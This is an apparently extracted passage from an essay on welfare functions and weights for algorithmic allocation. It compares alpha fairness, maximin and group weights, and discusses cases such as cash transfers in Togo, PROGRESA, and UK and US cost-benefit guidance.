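Economists compare these forms by the simple conditions, or axioms, that each one satisfies. The Pareto condition requires welfare to rise whenever a policy makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Symmetry requires welfare to stay the same if two people swap levels of well-being. The Pigou–Dalton condition requires welfare to rise when a better-off person gives up some well-being and a worse-off person gains the same amount, as long as the transfer is less than half the gap between them.

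In the table, u is one person's well-being and each sum runs over everyone affected. The function φ is concave and rises with u, but more and more slowly.

| Form | Welfare | Pareto | Symmetry | Pigou–Dalton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Σ u | Yes | Yes | No, transfers change nothing |
| Sum of a concave function | Σ φ(u) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alpha fairness, with α above 0 | Σ u^(1−α) / (1−α), or Σ log u if α = 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
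| Maximin | The smallest u | In part | Yes | In part |
| Fixed group weights | Σ ψ(g) × u | Yes, if every weight is above 0 | No | No |

Defenders of the utilitarian sum consider its equal weights impartial, while critics point out that it justifies taking from the worst-off person whenever someone better off gains slightly more than that person loses. A concave function is just as impartial between people, but it gives more weight to a unit of gain when the recipient has less.

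Maximin only partly satisfies two of the conditions because it depends solely on the welfare of the worst off. A gain to anyone else does not count as an improvement. Fixed group weights fail symmetry by design. They fail Pigou–Dalton because moving a unit from a poor member of a low-weight group to a rich member of a high-weight group raises the total.

The best-known concave form is alpha fairness, in which one number, α, sets how strongly the planner favours the worse off. At α = 0 it is the utilitarian sum, and as α grows without limit it approaches maximin. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, explain which conditions single out this family. If a planner's ranking of policies satisfies symmetry, favours a policy under which everyone gains, ignores people who fare the same under both policies, and has no sudden jumps, then welfare must be a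 sum of one function applied to each person's well-being. Requiring that the ranking never change when everyone's well-being is multiplied by the same number leaves only the alpha family. Pigou–Dalton then requires α to be above zero. A planner who thinks inequality matters more when everybody is close to starvation will reject the multiplication condition.

Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, translate α into an exchange rate. If one person is twice as well off as another, a small gain to the worse-off person makes up for a loss 2^α times as large to the better-off one, which is twice as large at α = 1 and eight times as large at α = 3. They object that α has no meaning outside the formula, so a planner has little basis for choosing it.

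Chen and Hooker prefer a threshold measured in the same units as well-being, with priority for anyone within that distance of the worst off. A health planner can at least discuss whether a gap of two healthy years makes a patient disadvantaged. In an earlier version by Hooker and Williams, pushing everyone inside the threshold down to the lowest level did not reduce the social welfare score. Chen and Hooker fix this by raising the worst-off person first, then the next worst off, and so on.

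One argument for α = 1 comes from bargaining theory. Setting α = 1 means maximising the sum of the logarithms of everyone's well-being, which is the same as maximising the product of their well-being. The mathematician John Nash derived this rule from a set of axioms about bargaining. But bargainers start from what each would get if the talks failed, and Chen and Hooker point out that an unfair starting point can lead to an unfair bargain.

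### The running example under each rule

Suppose the planner treats each group's expected successes as that group's well-being. The groups are the same size, so totals and averages give the same answers.

| Rule | Places for A and B | Successes in A and B | Total successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (α = 0) | 30 and 20 | 24.0 and 14.0 | 38.0 |
| Product (α = 1) | 26 and 24 | 21.2 and 16.2 | 37.4 |
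| Alpha fairness, α = 2 | 24 and 26 | 19.8 and 17.3 | 37.1 |
| Maximin over groups | 22 and 28 | 18.4 and 18.4 | 36.8 |
| Weight of 1.5 on group B | 20 and 30 | 17.0 and 19.5 | 36.5 |

The change in the product depends on the percentage change in each group's successes. Moving one place from a group A applicant with a 0.7 chance of success to a group B applicant with a 0.55 chance cuts group A's 24 successes by about 3% and raises group B's 14 by about 4%, so the product rises. After four such moves, the percentage loss and gain almost cancel, and the planner stops.

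A fixed weight, by contrast, doesn't depend on how well a group is doing. At a weight of 1.5, a group B applicant with a 0.55 chance counts as 0.825, which is more than 0.7, so all ten of these applicants displace people from group A. Group B's weight stays at 1.5 even though the group ends up ahead.

Equality between the groups reduces total successes by only about 3% here, because the applicants at the margin have similar chances of success. If group B's next applicants had a 0.2 chance instead of 0.55, the same rules would reduce the total far more.

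### Levelling down and the price of priority

Someone who cares only about equality could achieve it more quickly by closing about 14 of group A's 30 places. Both groups would then have 14 successes, but nobody in group B would gain anything. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Closing the places lowers both the sum and the product. Maximin ranks the two options equally because the worse-off group has 14 successes either way. This tie is possible because maximin satisfies Pareto only in part.

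Heidari and colleagues illustrate the objection with predicted salaries. One model gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. A measure of inequality rates the first model as better, although four of the five people do better under the second and the fifth loses only 0.02. The welfare measure used by Heidari and colleagues rates the second model as better.

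Maximin, however, selects the same model as the measure of inequality, because the worst-off person gets 0.8 under that model rather than 0.78. Choosing that model would give up a fifth of the total benefit to save one person a trivial loss. Alpha fairness ranks the first model higher only if α is about 65 or more, so a planner can give the worse off high priority without choosing it.

Unlimited priority reduces the expected number of successes even further when a planner applies it to individual applicants. Fifty people must go without a place. If the planner picks names, the worst-off applicants get nothing under every plan, so maximin cannot rank the plans. If the planner draws lots, maximin equalises everybody's overall chance of getting a place and succeeding. Applicants with a 0.9 chance of success then get a place 32% of the time, and those with a 0.35 chance get one 83% of the time.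 The expected number of successes falls from 38 to 29.

That result looks perverse because it treats a low chance of success as hardship. The same thing can happen less visibly. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, trained a model on German credit records and divided a hypothetical loan budget among 200 people. They defined each applicant's well-being as the chance of repayment times the size of the loan. Maximizing the utilitarian sum gave older applicants a larger share of what they had requested than it gave applicants under 35. Maximizing the sum of logarithms gave a more even result without group weights.

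But the logarithm of chance times loan is the logarithm of the chance plus the logarithm of the loan, and the planner controls only the loan. The repayment predictions therefore have no effect on the best plan, which lends everyone the same amount unless they asked for less. The result is more even because the plan ignores the predictions, and the calculation doesn't measure who needs the money.

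Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, separate how well off a person already is from what selection would add. Suppose one person is at 1.0 and would gain 0.5, while another is at 0.5 and would gain 0.4. A planner who maximizes the sum selects the first person because the gain is larger. At α = 1 the planner selects the second, whose well-being would rise by 80% instead of 50%. In most of their scenarios, a higher α means more places for the disadvantaged group. In one scenario, selection would harm a third of that group, as when someone takes on a mortgage, can't repay it and gets evicted. Even at an extreme α, the planner then selects no more than two-thirds of the group.

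### Behind a veil of ignorance

The axioms show what each form commits a planner to, but they don't determine how much priority the worse off should have. The best-known attempt to settle that is a thought experiment in which you choose a policy from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which member of society you will be. Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both argued from this position but reached opposite ends of the alpha family.

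In *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, Liang and Lu put both answers into one formula:

W = Σ p(i) × φ(u(i))

Here p(i) is the chance of turning out to be person i, and φ expresses the chooser's attitude to risk. Harsanyi's chooser is neutral about risk, so φ is a straight line and W is average well-being. If φ is concave, the chooser dislikes risk and will accept a lower average for a narrower spread. For example, if φ(u) = √u and the chooser has an equal chance of being either of two people, the chooser prefers both having well-being of 2 to one having 1 and the other 3. As the dislike of risk grows without limit, the formula approaches Rawls's maximin, which counts only the worst position.

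The disagreement is therefore about how a rational person would treat the gamble. As Chen and Hooker summarise Rawls, no rational person would accept a policy that left her worst off unless every other policy would have left her even worse off. A critic can reply that nobody lives this way, since people cross roads for small gains at a tiny risk of death. Harsanyi's defenders can add that if u already reflects how a person feels about risk, applying a concave φ to it counts her dislike of risk twice. Rawls also meant his principle for a society's basic institutions and the goods that any rational person would want. Applying it to one bank's loan algorithm goes well beyond what he argued for.

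Liang and Lu adapt the experiment to groups by drawing identity in two stages. The chooser first learns which group they belong to, and then a second draw settles everything else. If they dislike the first risk more than the second, welfare becomes

W = Σ p(g) × φ(U(g))

where U(g) is the average well-being of group g. The rules for group totals in the running example are of this type. Under the plan with the most successes, a person behind the veil has a 38% chance of ending up with a successful place, but after the first draw that chance becomes 48% in group A or 28% in group B. Under maximin over groups it is 36.8% in both.

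Choosing the 36.8% means giving up 1.2 percentage points to avoid the group gamble. Someone who cares only about their final chances would refuse this trade, because they don't mind when they learn their group. One reason to accept it is that group membership lasts. A person with poor prospects in one lottery may do well in the next, but a member of group B may face the same disadvantage when applying for a job, a loan and a flat.

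### A welfare floor in training

Heidari and colleagues used the single-draw version of the veil to train predictive models. They gave each person a benefit that depended on the model's prediction and the true outcome. In their classification test, the benefit was 0 for people wrongly denied a favourable label, 1 for people labelled correctly, and 1.5 for people wrongly given a favourable label. They then applied a concave function to the benefits and trained the most accurate model that kept the average of the resulting values above a floor.

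In tests on the COMPAS data and on crime figures for American communities, raising the floor made predictions less accurate, reduced inequality between individuals, and narrowed the gaps in error rates between racial groups. In the COMPAS test, those gaps closed completely once nearly everyone got the favourable label.

In the crime data, the model met a high floor mainly by adding a constant to every prediction. The difference in average predictions between mostly white neighbourhoods and the others narrowed at first and then returned to about its original size. The model could add a constant only because the method doesn't limit how many favourable predictions it can make. A programme with 50 places can't accept everyone, and a bank that inflates every applicant's estimated chance of repayment will lend to people who default. Mullainathan and his co-authors avoid this problem by considering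 equity only in the decision rule.

### Priority to people or to groups

A planner may favour a group because its members tend to be worse off, or because the planner thinks the group itself has a claim, for instance because banks refused its members loans for decades. These reasons often support the same policy, but they have different implications for a well-off member of a poor group and a poor member of a rich one.

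Suppose a person's well-being is either 40 or 10. In the rich group, 80% of people are at 40, so the average is 34. In the poor group, 80% are at 10, so the average is 16. The table shows how much a small gain to each person counts, where the same gain to a well-off member of the rich group counts as 1.

| Welfare function | Well-off member of the poor group | Poor member of the rich group | Poor member of the poor group |
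|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of logarithms over individuals | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of logarithms of group averages | 2.1 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Fixed weight of 2 on the poor group | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Fixed weight of 2, with logarithms over individuals | 2 | 4 | 8 |

If the reason for giving a group priority is that its members are worse off, the function over individuals fits best. It ignores group labels and helps poor people in every group. The group-based functions in the second and third rows give a well-off member of the poor group twice the priority of a poor member of the rich group. As the poor group catches up, its priority fades under the function of group averages but stays the same under the fixed weight.

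Rambachan and colleagues base their group weight mostly on present disadvantage, so the weight stands in for information about individuals. This is sensible when an employer knows an applicant's race but nothing about their circumstances. When the data include family income or wealth, a planner concerned with present disadvantage should use those instead of the group weight.

A claim based on past injustice supports a group weight more directly. Accepting such a claim means giving up symmetry, because two people who are equally well off today may have different claims. A defender of symmetry can answer that present hardship already reflects the injustice's lasting effects. But some victims and their descendants have done well despite the injustice, and if the claim rests on past injustice, they are still owed something.

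Even so, one fixed number expresses the claim crudely. It gives the same priority to a family that suffered the injustice and to one that joined the group later, and that priority continues after any losses have been made up. A planner who took the claim seriously would want to know who lost what and how much compensation they had already received.

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that group weights can achieve outcomes a concave function can't. The paper studies how to spend a limited budget of human feedback when training a language model to reflect different people's preferences. An AI model predicts any preferences the researchers don't collect. The construction in the proof works, for example, when the model represents one person's preferences with a score of 0.8 and another's with 0.4, and one piece of feedback would raise either score to 1. Maximizing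 the sum of the scores would give the feedback to the second person, and a concave function would favor that person even more strongly because they are worse off. If the application has a special duty to serve the first person perfectly, the planner needs to give that person more than three times the second person's weight.

In their experiments on simulated users, doubling the weight on a randomly chosen tenth of them raised that group's score by 9 to 10 percentage points. The group took more than a third of the budget, and scores fell on average and among the worst-served tenth. Adding strong concavity, equivalent to α = 6, recovered 1.2 to 1.5 points for the worst-served tenth and reduced the favoured group's gain. The researchers also prove that if exactly one allocation does best for the worst-off person, a high enough α will select it whatever the weights are. So a planner who wants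 to give priority to both a chosen group and the worst-off has to keep α moderate.

### Cash transfers in Togo

Researchers have used a concave welfare function to evaluate an emergency cash programme in Togo. In 2020 the government was paying people who had lost work in the pandemic and wanted to extend the payments to the rural poor, but it had no register of household incomes. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) trained a model to estimate poverty from mobile phone records. The government used it to choose recipients in the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest districts. The expanded programme paid hundreds of thousands of people between November 2020 and August 2021, according to *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021).

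To compare ways of choosing recipients, Aiken and colleagues added any transfer a person received to that person's consumption and applied alpha fairness with α = 3. An extra dollar therefore counts eight times as much for someone who consumes half as much. They assumed a budget of $4 million for 154,238 registrants, or $25.93 each. A programme that paid only 29% of registrants, the share the real budget allowed, could give each recipient about $89. They calculated welfare under each method for every possible share of registrants paid.

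In the rural programme, the phone model produced more welfare than the other methods the government could have used. In a simulated national programme, it did about as well as paying everyone in the poorest areas. When the number of recipients was well chosen, every targeting method produced more welfare than paying everybody the same small sum.

These rankings depend on the form of the function. Under a utilitarian sum of consumption, every method would have scored the same, because $4 million adds $4 million to total consumption whoever receives it. Finding the poor raises the score only because the researchers chose to give a dollar more weight when it goes to a poorer person. Aiken and colleagues took α = 3 from earlier work on cash transfers.

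The phone model was the best feasible method, but it still missed 53% of the poorest 29%, compared with 59% to 78% for the feasible alternatives. The survey behind the rural comparison didn't measure consumption, so the researchers estimated it from household characteristics and possessions, which explained about 48% of the variation. A follow-up, *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022), notes that the phone model's accuracy differed between regions.

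Other choices also affect welfare, such as how many people to pay, how much to give each and what data to collect. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, treat all these as decisions for the planner and calculate how the best achievable welfare changes with each one. They applied the method to cash transfers in Ethiopia and concluded that the best investment depends on each programme's data, budget and current design.

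The Togo function did not weight people by group. Aiken and colleagues warned that a gain for society as a whole might not benefit every group equally, so they checked fairness separately. The phone model was no more likely to wrongly exclude women than men, and differences between ethnic groups were small. Choosing recipients by area produced the largest disparities.

In the programme's first phase, in and around the capital, the government had already favoured women by paying them $22.50 a month, compared with $20 for men. A social welfare function based only on consumption would justify that difference only if the women were poorer.

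The calculation left out the larger gap between men and women, which was in phone ownership. People needed a phone to receive the money, and the researchers compared methods only among phone users. In a survey from 2018 and 2019, 71% of rural men owned a phone, compared with 33% of rural women. Most rural women at that time would have had no term of their own in the sum, so no choice of α could have given them priority.

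## Finding the welfare weights and deciding who sets them

Every rule for combining gains across groups contains a number that somebody has to supply. The researchers in Togo took α = 3 from earlier work on cash transfers, and the weight of 1.5 on group B in the running example had no source.

The weight doesn't always have to be precise. The table shows the best plan in the running example for different weights on group B, with group A's weight fixed at 1.

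| Weight on group B | Places for A and B | Total successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 to 0.92 | 40 and 10 | 37.5 |
| 0.92 to 1.27 | 30 and 20 | 38.0 |
| 1.27 to 1.78 | 20 and 30 | 36.5 |
| 1.78 to 2.57 | 10 and 40 | 33.0 |

A disagreement about the weight matters only if it changes who is admitted. Weights of 1.3 and 1.7 lead to the same 50 admissions, but choosing 1.2 instead of 1.3 changes who gets ten of the places. A planner can infer the weight from existing decisions, ask people, or use a government's official figures.

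### Working backwards from decisions

Hu and Chen's proof that some set of welfare weights makes any classifier's decisions the best ones also shows how to calculate those weights. If a planner has divided a budget in the best possible way, moving a little money from one person to another can't raise welfare. An extra pound must therefore add the same amount to the social welfare function whoever gets it:

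w(i) × m(i) = k

When decisions maximise welfare, w(i) × m(i) = k for each person i, where w(i) is the person's welfare weight, m(i) is how much they gain from a little more of the resource, and k is a constant that depends on the size of the budget. A person's implied weight is therefore k / m(i), which is inversely proportional to their marginal gain. Suppose a lender's decisions leave one customer with £40,000 and another with £10,000, and an extra pound does four times as much good for the poorer customer. Those decisions maximise welfare only if the richer customer's well-being counts four times as much.

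The formula is much less informative about yes-or-no decisions. Hu and Chen say their proof still holds if m(i) is the whole gain from being selected. But that gain is the same whether or not the classifier selects the person, so the formula produces the same weights whatever the classifier decides. The theorem is still true, but with those weights, any 50 of the 100 applicants in the running example would be an equally good choice.

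*Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kasy and Abebe, 2020) shows that yes-or-no decisions usually give only an upper or lower limit on a person's welfare weight. If a place costs c, selecting someone implies that their weight is above c divided by their gain, and rejecting them implies that it is below. Decisions give the exact weight only when the planner draws lots, because a lottery makes sense only if selecting and rejecting the person are equally good.

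The plan with 30 places for group A and 20 for group B is therefore consistent with any weight on group B between 0.92 and 1.27. If an admissions office instead gives each group 25 places, it admits everyone at 0.9 and 0.8 in group A and everyone at 0.75 and 0.65 in group B. It fills the last five places in each group with half of the applicants at 0.7 in group A and half of those at 0.55 in group B. This plan is the best one only if swapping an applicant at 0.7 in group A for one at 0.55 in group B, or the reverse, wouldn't raise welfare. A 0.55 chance of success in group B must then count as much as a 0.7 chance in group A, so group B's weight must be 0.7 / 0.55 = 14/11, or about 1.27 times group A's.

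The office may not actually hold this weight, which makes every split from 30 and 20 to 20 and 30 equally good and so permits the equal split without favouring it. The office could instead be applying alpha fairness between the groups, with α at about 1.2 and no group weight, which would make the equal split the single best plan. Or it may think that equal numbers are fair and have never considered an exchange rate. We can't tell from its decisions which explanation is right.

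An analyst also needs to know how much each person gains. If a programme puts poor people first, its designers may be giving them extra weight, or they may be weighting everyone equally and putting poor people first because they gain more. If poor people gain much more, the same ranking may even imply a higher weight on the rich. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022) develops a method for separating these explanations and applies it to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor families an average of about $20 a month if they visited doctors regularly or sent their children to school.

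The Mexican government had randomly chosen 320 of 506 villages to join the programme in 1998 and made the rest wait until 2000, so the researchers could estimate how much the programme helped different types of household. They measured consumption, children's sick days and missed school days in 6,642 households with children, then looked for the welfare weights that best explained how the government had ranked those households.

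The government's ranking implied an 11.7% lower welfare weight on indigenous households than on otherwise similar ones, with a margin of error from about 4% to 19%. It ranked indigenous households 47% higher, but they gained so much more from the programme that equal weights would have ranked them higher still. The implied weight rose by 5.7% for each extra person in the household and was 32.8% lower if the household head had a high school education.

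Mexican officials ranked households by a score designed to identify poverty, and the score didn't predict who would benefit most. The weights implied by their ranking therefore don't show that they cared less about indigenous people. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that implied weights can differ from officials' real preferences if the officials misjudge a programme's effects. They suggest showing officials the weights so that those who disagree with them can change the policy.

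The results also depend on what the analyst includes. The method treats any omitted outcome as having no value. If officials are racially biased and the analyst leaves out race, the bias may look like a preference about income. Some values are hard to estimate even with data on thousands of households. The best estimate for health implied that the government preferred children to be sick, though the margin of error included a small value on preventing sickness.

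Even a perfect estimate would only describe the weights behind a policy, not justify them. A planner who copies weights from past decisions repeats the mistake Mullainathan saw in Amazon's hiring tool, which he believed predicted what recruiters would do. Implied weights are more useful for auditing a policy, because they give critics specific numbers to dispute.

### Asking people

Björkegren and colleagues also surveyed 315 Mexican residents in 2021. They asked which households should receive help and used lists of hypothetical choices to find the point at which each person considered two options equally good. The answers implied a weight on indigenous households about 6% lower than on other households, but the margin of error included equal and higher weights.

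For every household characteristic except the age of the household head, the researchers couldn't rule out that residents and the original ranking implied the same weight. This is weak evidence of agreement, because both sets of estimates were imprecise. But residents valued preventing a child's sick day at about 34% of a day's consumption, while the ranking implied a value of 2% at most.

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, propose building people's stated preferences into the algorithm's objective. Their example is free rides to court in Santa Clara County, California, where Vietnamese residents tend to live further from the courthouse than white residents. They used data from 22,283 public defender cases to simulate an $80,000 programme that got as many people to court as possible. It spent $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client. A policymaker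 who dislikes that gap could instead maximise

U = average value of the outcomes − Σ λ(g) × |spending per person in group g − average spending per person|

The sum runs over the groups, and λ(g) measures how much value the policymaker would give up to bring spending on group g closer to the average. The researchers suggest asking policymakers to compare outcomes, then choosing the λ that best fits their answers.

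This λ penalises unequal spending in either direction, whether or not the money gets anyone to court. A higher welfare weight on Vietnamese clients instead makes each extra court appearance by one of them count for more.

The researchers also polled 136 Americans in another version of the survey about rides to court. The sample matched the US population by sex, age and ethnicity, and the researchers randomized the order of the options so that the first one wouldn't anchor everyone's answers in the same way. On average, Democrats and Republicans both wanted about half the rides to go to Black clients, but opinions varied widely within each party.

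If a planner used the average answer, every respondent would have an equal say, which is itself a choice of weights. The answer of someone who depends on a public defender and could go to jail for missing a hearing would count no more than the answer of someone who will never need a ride.

The poll also can't show whether people were weighing equality against the number of court appearances. In the version with 144 respondents, the equal split meant 20 fewer court appearances than the most efficient plan. Someone who chose it may have thought equality was worth losing 20 appearances, or may want an equal split no matter how many are lost. Only the first person is making a trade-off that a number can describe. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to change the number of appearances lost and ask again.

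People's answers also depend on what is being given out. In a survey experiment in *Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (2021), online workers, mostly in the United States, compared two people and chose which one it would be fairer to help. They thought it fair to consider a person's upbringing when allocating affordable housing, but not when allocating a COVID medication, so a planner can't assume that a weight measured for one programme will suit another. Their answers also differed along party lines.

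According to HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide for officials assessing policies, surveys about what people would pay for something are often biased or inconsistent. The Treasury tells officials to use such surveys only if they lack reliable evidence from people's behaviour. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also treat their poll as only one input into a policy decision.

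### Official weights

The Green Book gives officials a formula for weighting costs and benefits by income:

welfare weight of a group = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

Officials first adjust incomes for the size and make-up of households. They then divide the national median income by a group's income and raise the result to the power of 1.3. A group with half the median income gets a weight of 2.46, and a group with twice the median gets 0.41. The exponent is an estimate of how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. The formula is equivalent to alpha fairness applied to income, with α = 1.3, and gives poorer people much less priority than the α of 3 used in Togo.

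HM Treasury uses a different exponent when comparing present and future costs. Its *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets the corresponding figure at 1.0, while citing published estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. This difference could change who gets a place in the running example. Suppose success brings everyone the same pay rise, and group A's median income is 25% higher than group B's. With an exponent of 1.0, group B's weight is 1.25 times group A's, and group B gets 20 places. With an exponent of 1.3, group B's weight is 1.34 times group A's, and it gets 30 places.

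The United States had a similar policy for a short time. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal regulations, revised Circular A-4, its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. Cecot, Hahn and Imamoglu (2026) explain in *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?* that this version of the circular was the first to suggest that agencies could weight effects by income. OMB began applying it to proposed rules on 1 March 2024.

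In January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the revised Circular A-4 and bring back the 2003 version (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). OMB did so in February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The 2003 version encourages agencies to analyse who gains and who loses but doesn't mention weights. In Britain, HM Treasury kept its weighting formula in the much shorter Green Book it published in February 2026, and requires officials to show weighted results alongside unweighted ones.

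British officials seldom used distributional weights in practice, although OMB had defended weighting partly by pointing out that Britain had done it "for two decades". Cecot and colleagues examined 907 cost-benefit analyses of proposed policies in the United States, Britain and the European Union from 2016 to 2020, and found only five that used the weights. All five were among the 489 British analyses, and they mostly concerned transfers between richer and poorer people. The sample generally excluded taxes and public spending programmes, so British officials may have used weights more often overall than they did in this sample.

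Applying the weights also requires officials to work out who ends up with a benefit. Research commissioned for the Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) considers how benefits pass from one market to another. For example, a faster train may make a poor neighbourhood more attractive, and landlords may then raise rents. An analyst who gave the time savings a high weight because the passengers were poor would overstate the gain, since much of it would go to the landlords.

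Others object to the formula itself. The US weights assumed that everyone gets the same well-being from the same income. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* disputes that assumption and warns of waste if officials apply such weights to property losses. With the British weights, preventing £20 of flood damage in an area with half the median income counts as £49, while preventing £100 in an area with twice the median income counts as £41. A planner who uses these weights and can protect only one area will choose the poorer one, and total property losses will be £80 higher than if the richer area were protected.

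A critic can reply that the government should protect the richer area, tax it £30, and give the money to the poorer area, leaving both better off. This is a good argument if the government will collect the £30 and pass it on. If it won't, the poorer area is flooded without compensation.

The formula also produces extreme weights for people with very low incomes, such as a weight of 20 for someone with a tenth of the median income. One supporter of weighting, writing for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2025), recommends keeping all weights between 0.2 and 5, because researchers know little about how much extra money is worth to very poor or very rich people. In the United States, the weight would reach 0.2 at an income of about $140,000 and 5 at about $14,000, adjusted for household size. About 85% of households fall between those incomes.

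For many screening decisions, official weights supply only part of what Mullainathan's planner needs. They don't cover a group's claim based on past injustice, and an employer usually doesn't know what applicants' households earn. Using a racial group's median income instead would turn an income weight into a racial one, which discrimination law may forbid.

### Comparing one person's well-being with another's

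A planner can't use welfare weights to compare two people's well-being without a common scale, and it isn't clear that one exists. Economists often infer a person's well-being from their choices, but choices show only what that person prefers. Multiplying every number in one person's utility function by ten would make her gains look ten times as large compared with everyone else's, but it wouldn't change any choice the function predicts, so her choices can't show which scale is right.

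Hammitt (2026) concludes in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* that people have to choose weights by judgement. He finds no objective way to compare well-being between individuals, and every method of estimating the value of extra income relies on strong assumptions that its users don't always recognise.

Hammitt points out that a weight combines how much extra income improves someone's well-being with how much society values that improvement. People can therefore agree on a weight for different reasons. One planner may give group B a weight of 1.3 because success does more for its members. Another may choose the same weight because they think group B has a stronger claim to help, even though they think success does equal good in both groups. If new evidence showed that both groups benefited equally from success, only the first planner would have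 to change the weight.

Weights based on well-being can also have effects that many people would reject. Hammitt expects them to be smaller for older people than for younger people with the same income, partly because older people have fewer years left to live. A planner who uses these weights to help the poor could therefore end up giving pensioners lower priority.

But a planner who doubts that well-being can be compared still needs weights. Counting every pound or every success equally is also a judgement about how people's gains compare. A planner could avoid comparisons by making only changes that help someone and harm nobody, but that would rule out reassigning any of the 50 places once they have all gone to people who want them.

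### Who gets to choose

If setting the weights takes judgement, somebody's judgement has to prevail. Kasy and Abebe think discussions of fairness and equality overlook this, and they ask who gets to pick an algorithm's objective and why. In their view, that depends on who owns and controls the data and the algorithms. History and political choices produced that arrangement, and it could have been different. The same concern led Kasy to complain later that most definitions of bias encode the decision maker's interests.

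Kasy and Abebe propose implied welfare weights as one measure of power. Suppose a firm hires someone who will be £5,000 a year better off in the job, and rejects someone who would have been £20,000 better off. If hiring either would cost the same, this choice maximises the applicants' welfare only if a pound for the first person counts more than four times as much as a pound for the second. The firm never chose that ratio and probably just hired the more productive applicant. But Kasy and Abebe would say the ratio shows how much more social power the first applicant effectively has.

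Implied weights can be a misleading measure of power, as PROGRESA shows. Its ranking gave Indigenous households priority, but their implied weight was lower than that of other households, so by this measure they had less power. Their weight might instead have been low because officials didn't know how much those households would gain. Who controls the objective still matters, even if implied weights are a poor measure of power.

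Who sets the welfare weights matters because Mullainathan assumes a planner who serves society, while real algorithms have owners with their own interests. In the care-management case, a company chose to predict costs, and the patients had no say. Kasy and Abebe don't reject the welfare approach, and they cite Mullainathan's 2018 talk among the work they build on. But they object that a welfare function doesn't justify letting the person who wrote it decide.

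Mullainathan's Chicago lecture came before Kasy and Abebe's paper, but it partly answers their argument. Human decision makers also trade one group's interests against another's, and outsiders have great difficulty finding out what weight each group gets. A hiring manager may not know what objective they are pursuing, or may lie about it. The designer of an algorithm has to write the objective in code, where other people could read it.

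This reply answers concerns about disclosure better than concerns about control. Writing down an objective doesn't give the people it affects any power to change it, and a company can keep its code secret.

The code may also leave the trade-off unstated. The bail algorithm's objective, for example, contained no group weights, and a reader would have to realise that leaving them out has the same effect as setting them all to 1. To make the trade-off explicit, designers would also have to follow Mullainathan's advice to build equity into the objective, which writing code doesn't require.

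One way to separate the technical work from the choice of weights is to extend the Green Book's rule about showing weighted and unweighted results together. Analysts could publish the best plan for each range of weights, along with the number of places and successes each group would have under that plan. An elected body could then choose among the plans.

Mullainathan expected such choices to lead to "an uncomfortable conversation". In the running example, if the elected body chose a weight of 1.3, someone would have to tell ten group A applicants with a 0.7 chance of success that their places had gone to ten group B applicants with a 0.55 chance, because a success in group B counts for 1.3 times as much. If it chose 1.2, someone would have to tell those ten group B applicants that a success in their group counts for more, but not enough more to give them the places. An admissions officer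 deciding without an algorithm has to choose between the same 20 people, but can do it without stating a weight.

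## Deriving the decision rule from the welfare function

Once a planner has an outcome, a welfare function and a set of weights, they can calculate whom to admit. Mullainathan, Kleinberg, Ludwig and Rambachan did this for two slightly different welfare functions, in 2018 and in 2020. Both times they derived equity irrelevance, the result that a concern for equity changes each group's cut-off but not the prediction function. Designers who worry about fairness often change the prediction function instead, by hiding group membership from the algorithm or adding a fairness requirement to its training.

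### The 2018 theorem

Kleinberg and colleagues considered a college with a fixed number of places and two possible planners. An efficient planner cares only about how well the admitted students will perform. An equitable planner also wants to admit more students from a minority group. If S is the set of students admitted, the equitable planner maximises

φ(S) + γ(S)

where φ(S) is the value of the students' predicted performance and γ(S) rises with the number of minority students in S. The efficient planner maximises φ(S) alone. The main condition on φ is that replacing a student with one whose predicted performance is higher never reduces it. The average predicted grade meets this condition, and so does the expected number of graduates.

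The theorem is that the equitable planner can always get her best result by setting a number of places for each group and giving them to the applicants in that group with the highest predictions. She ranks the members of each group as the efficient planner does, and the two planners differ only in how many applicants they admit from each group.

The proof starts with any class that is best for the equitable planner. If that class includes one minority applicant but leaves out another with a higher prediction, the planner can swap them. The number of minority students stays the same, so γ doesn't change, and φ can't fall because the new student has the higher prediction. The same holds for two majority applicants. After enough swaps, the class consists of the top-ranked applicants from each group and is still at least as good as the original.

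In the running example, suppose a planner wants group B to have 30 places and gives them to the applicants at 0.75, 0.65 and 0.45. Replacing the ten applicants at 0.45 with the ten at 0.55 adds one expected success, and group B still has 30 places. The planner has no reason to refuse the swap, however much she cares about group B.

The proof assumes that she cares only about how many minority students get in. If she also wants to help those from poor families, a swap might replace a poor applicant with a rich one and make the class worse by her standards. She would then have to treat poor minority applicants as a separate group with their own cut-off.

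### From weights to cut-offs

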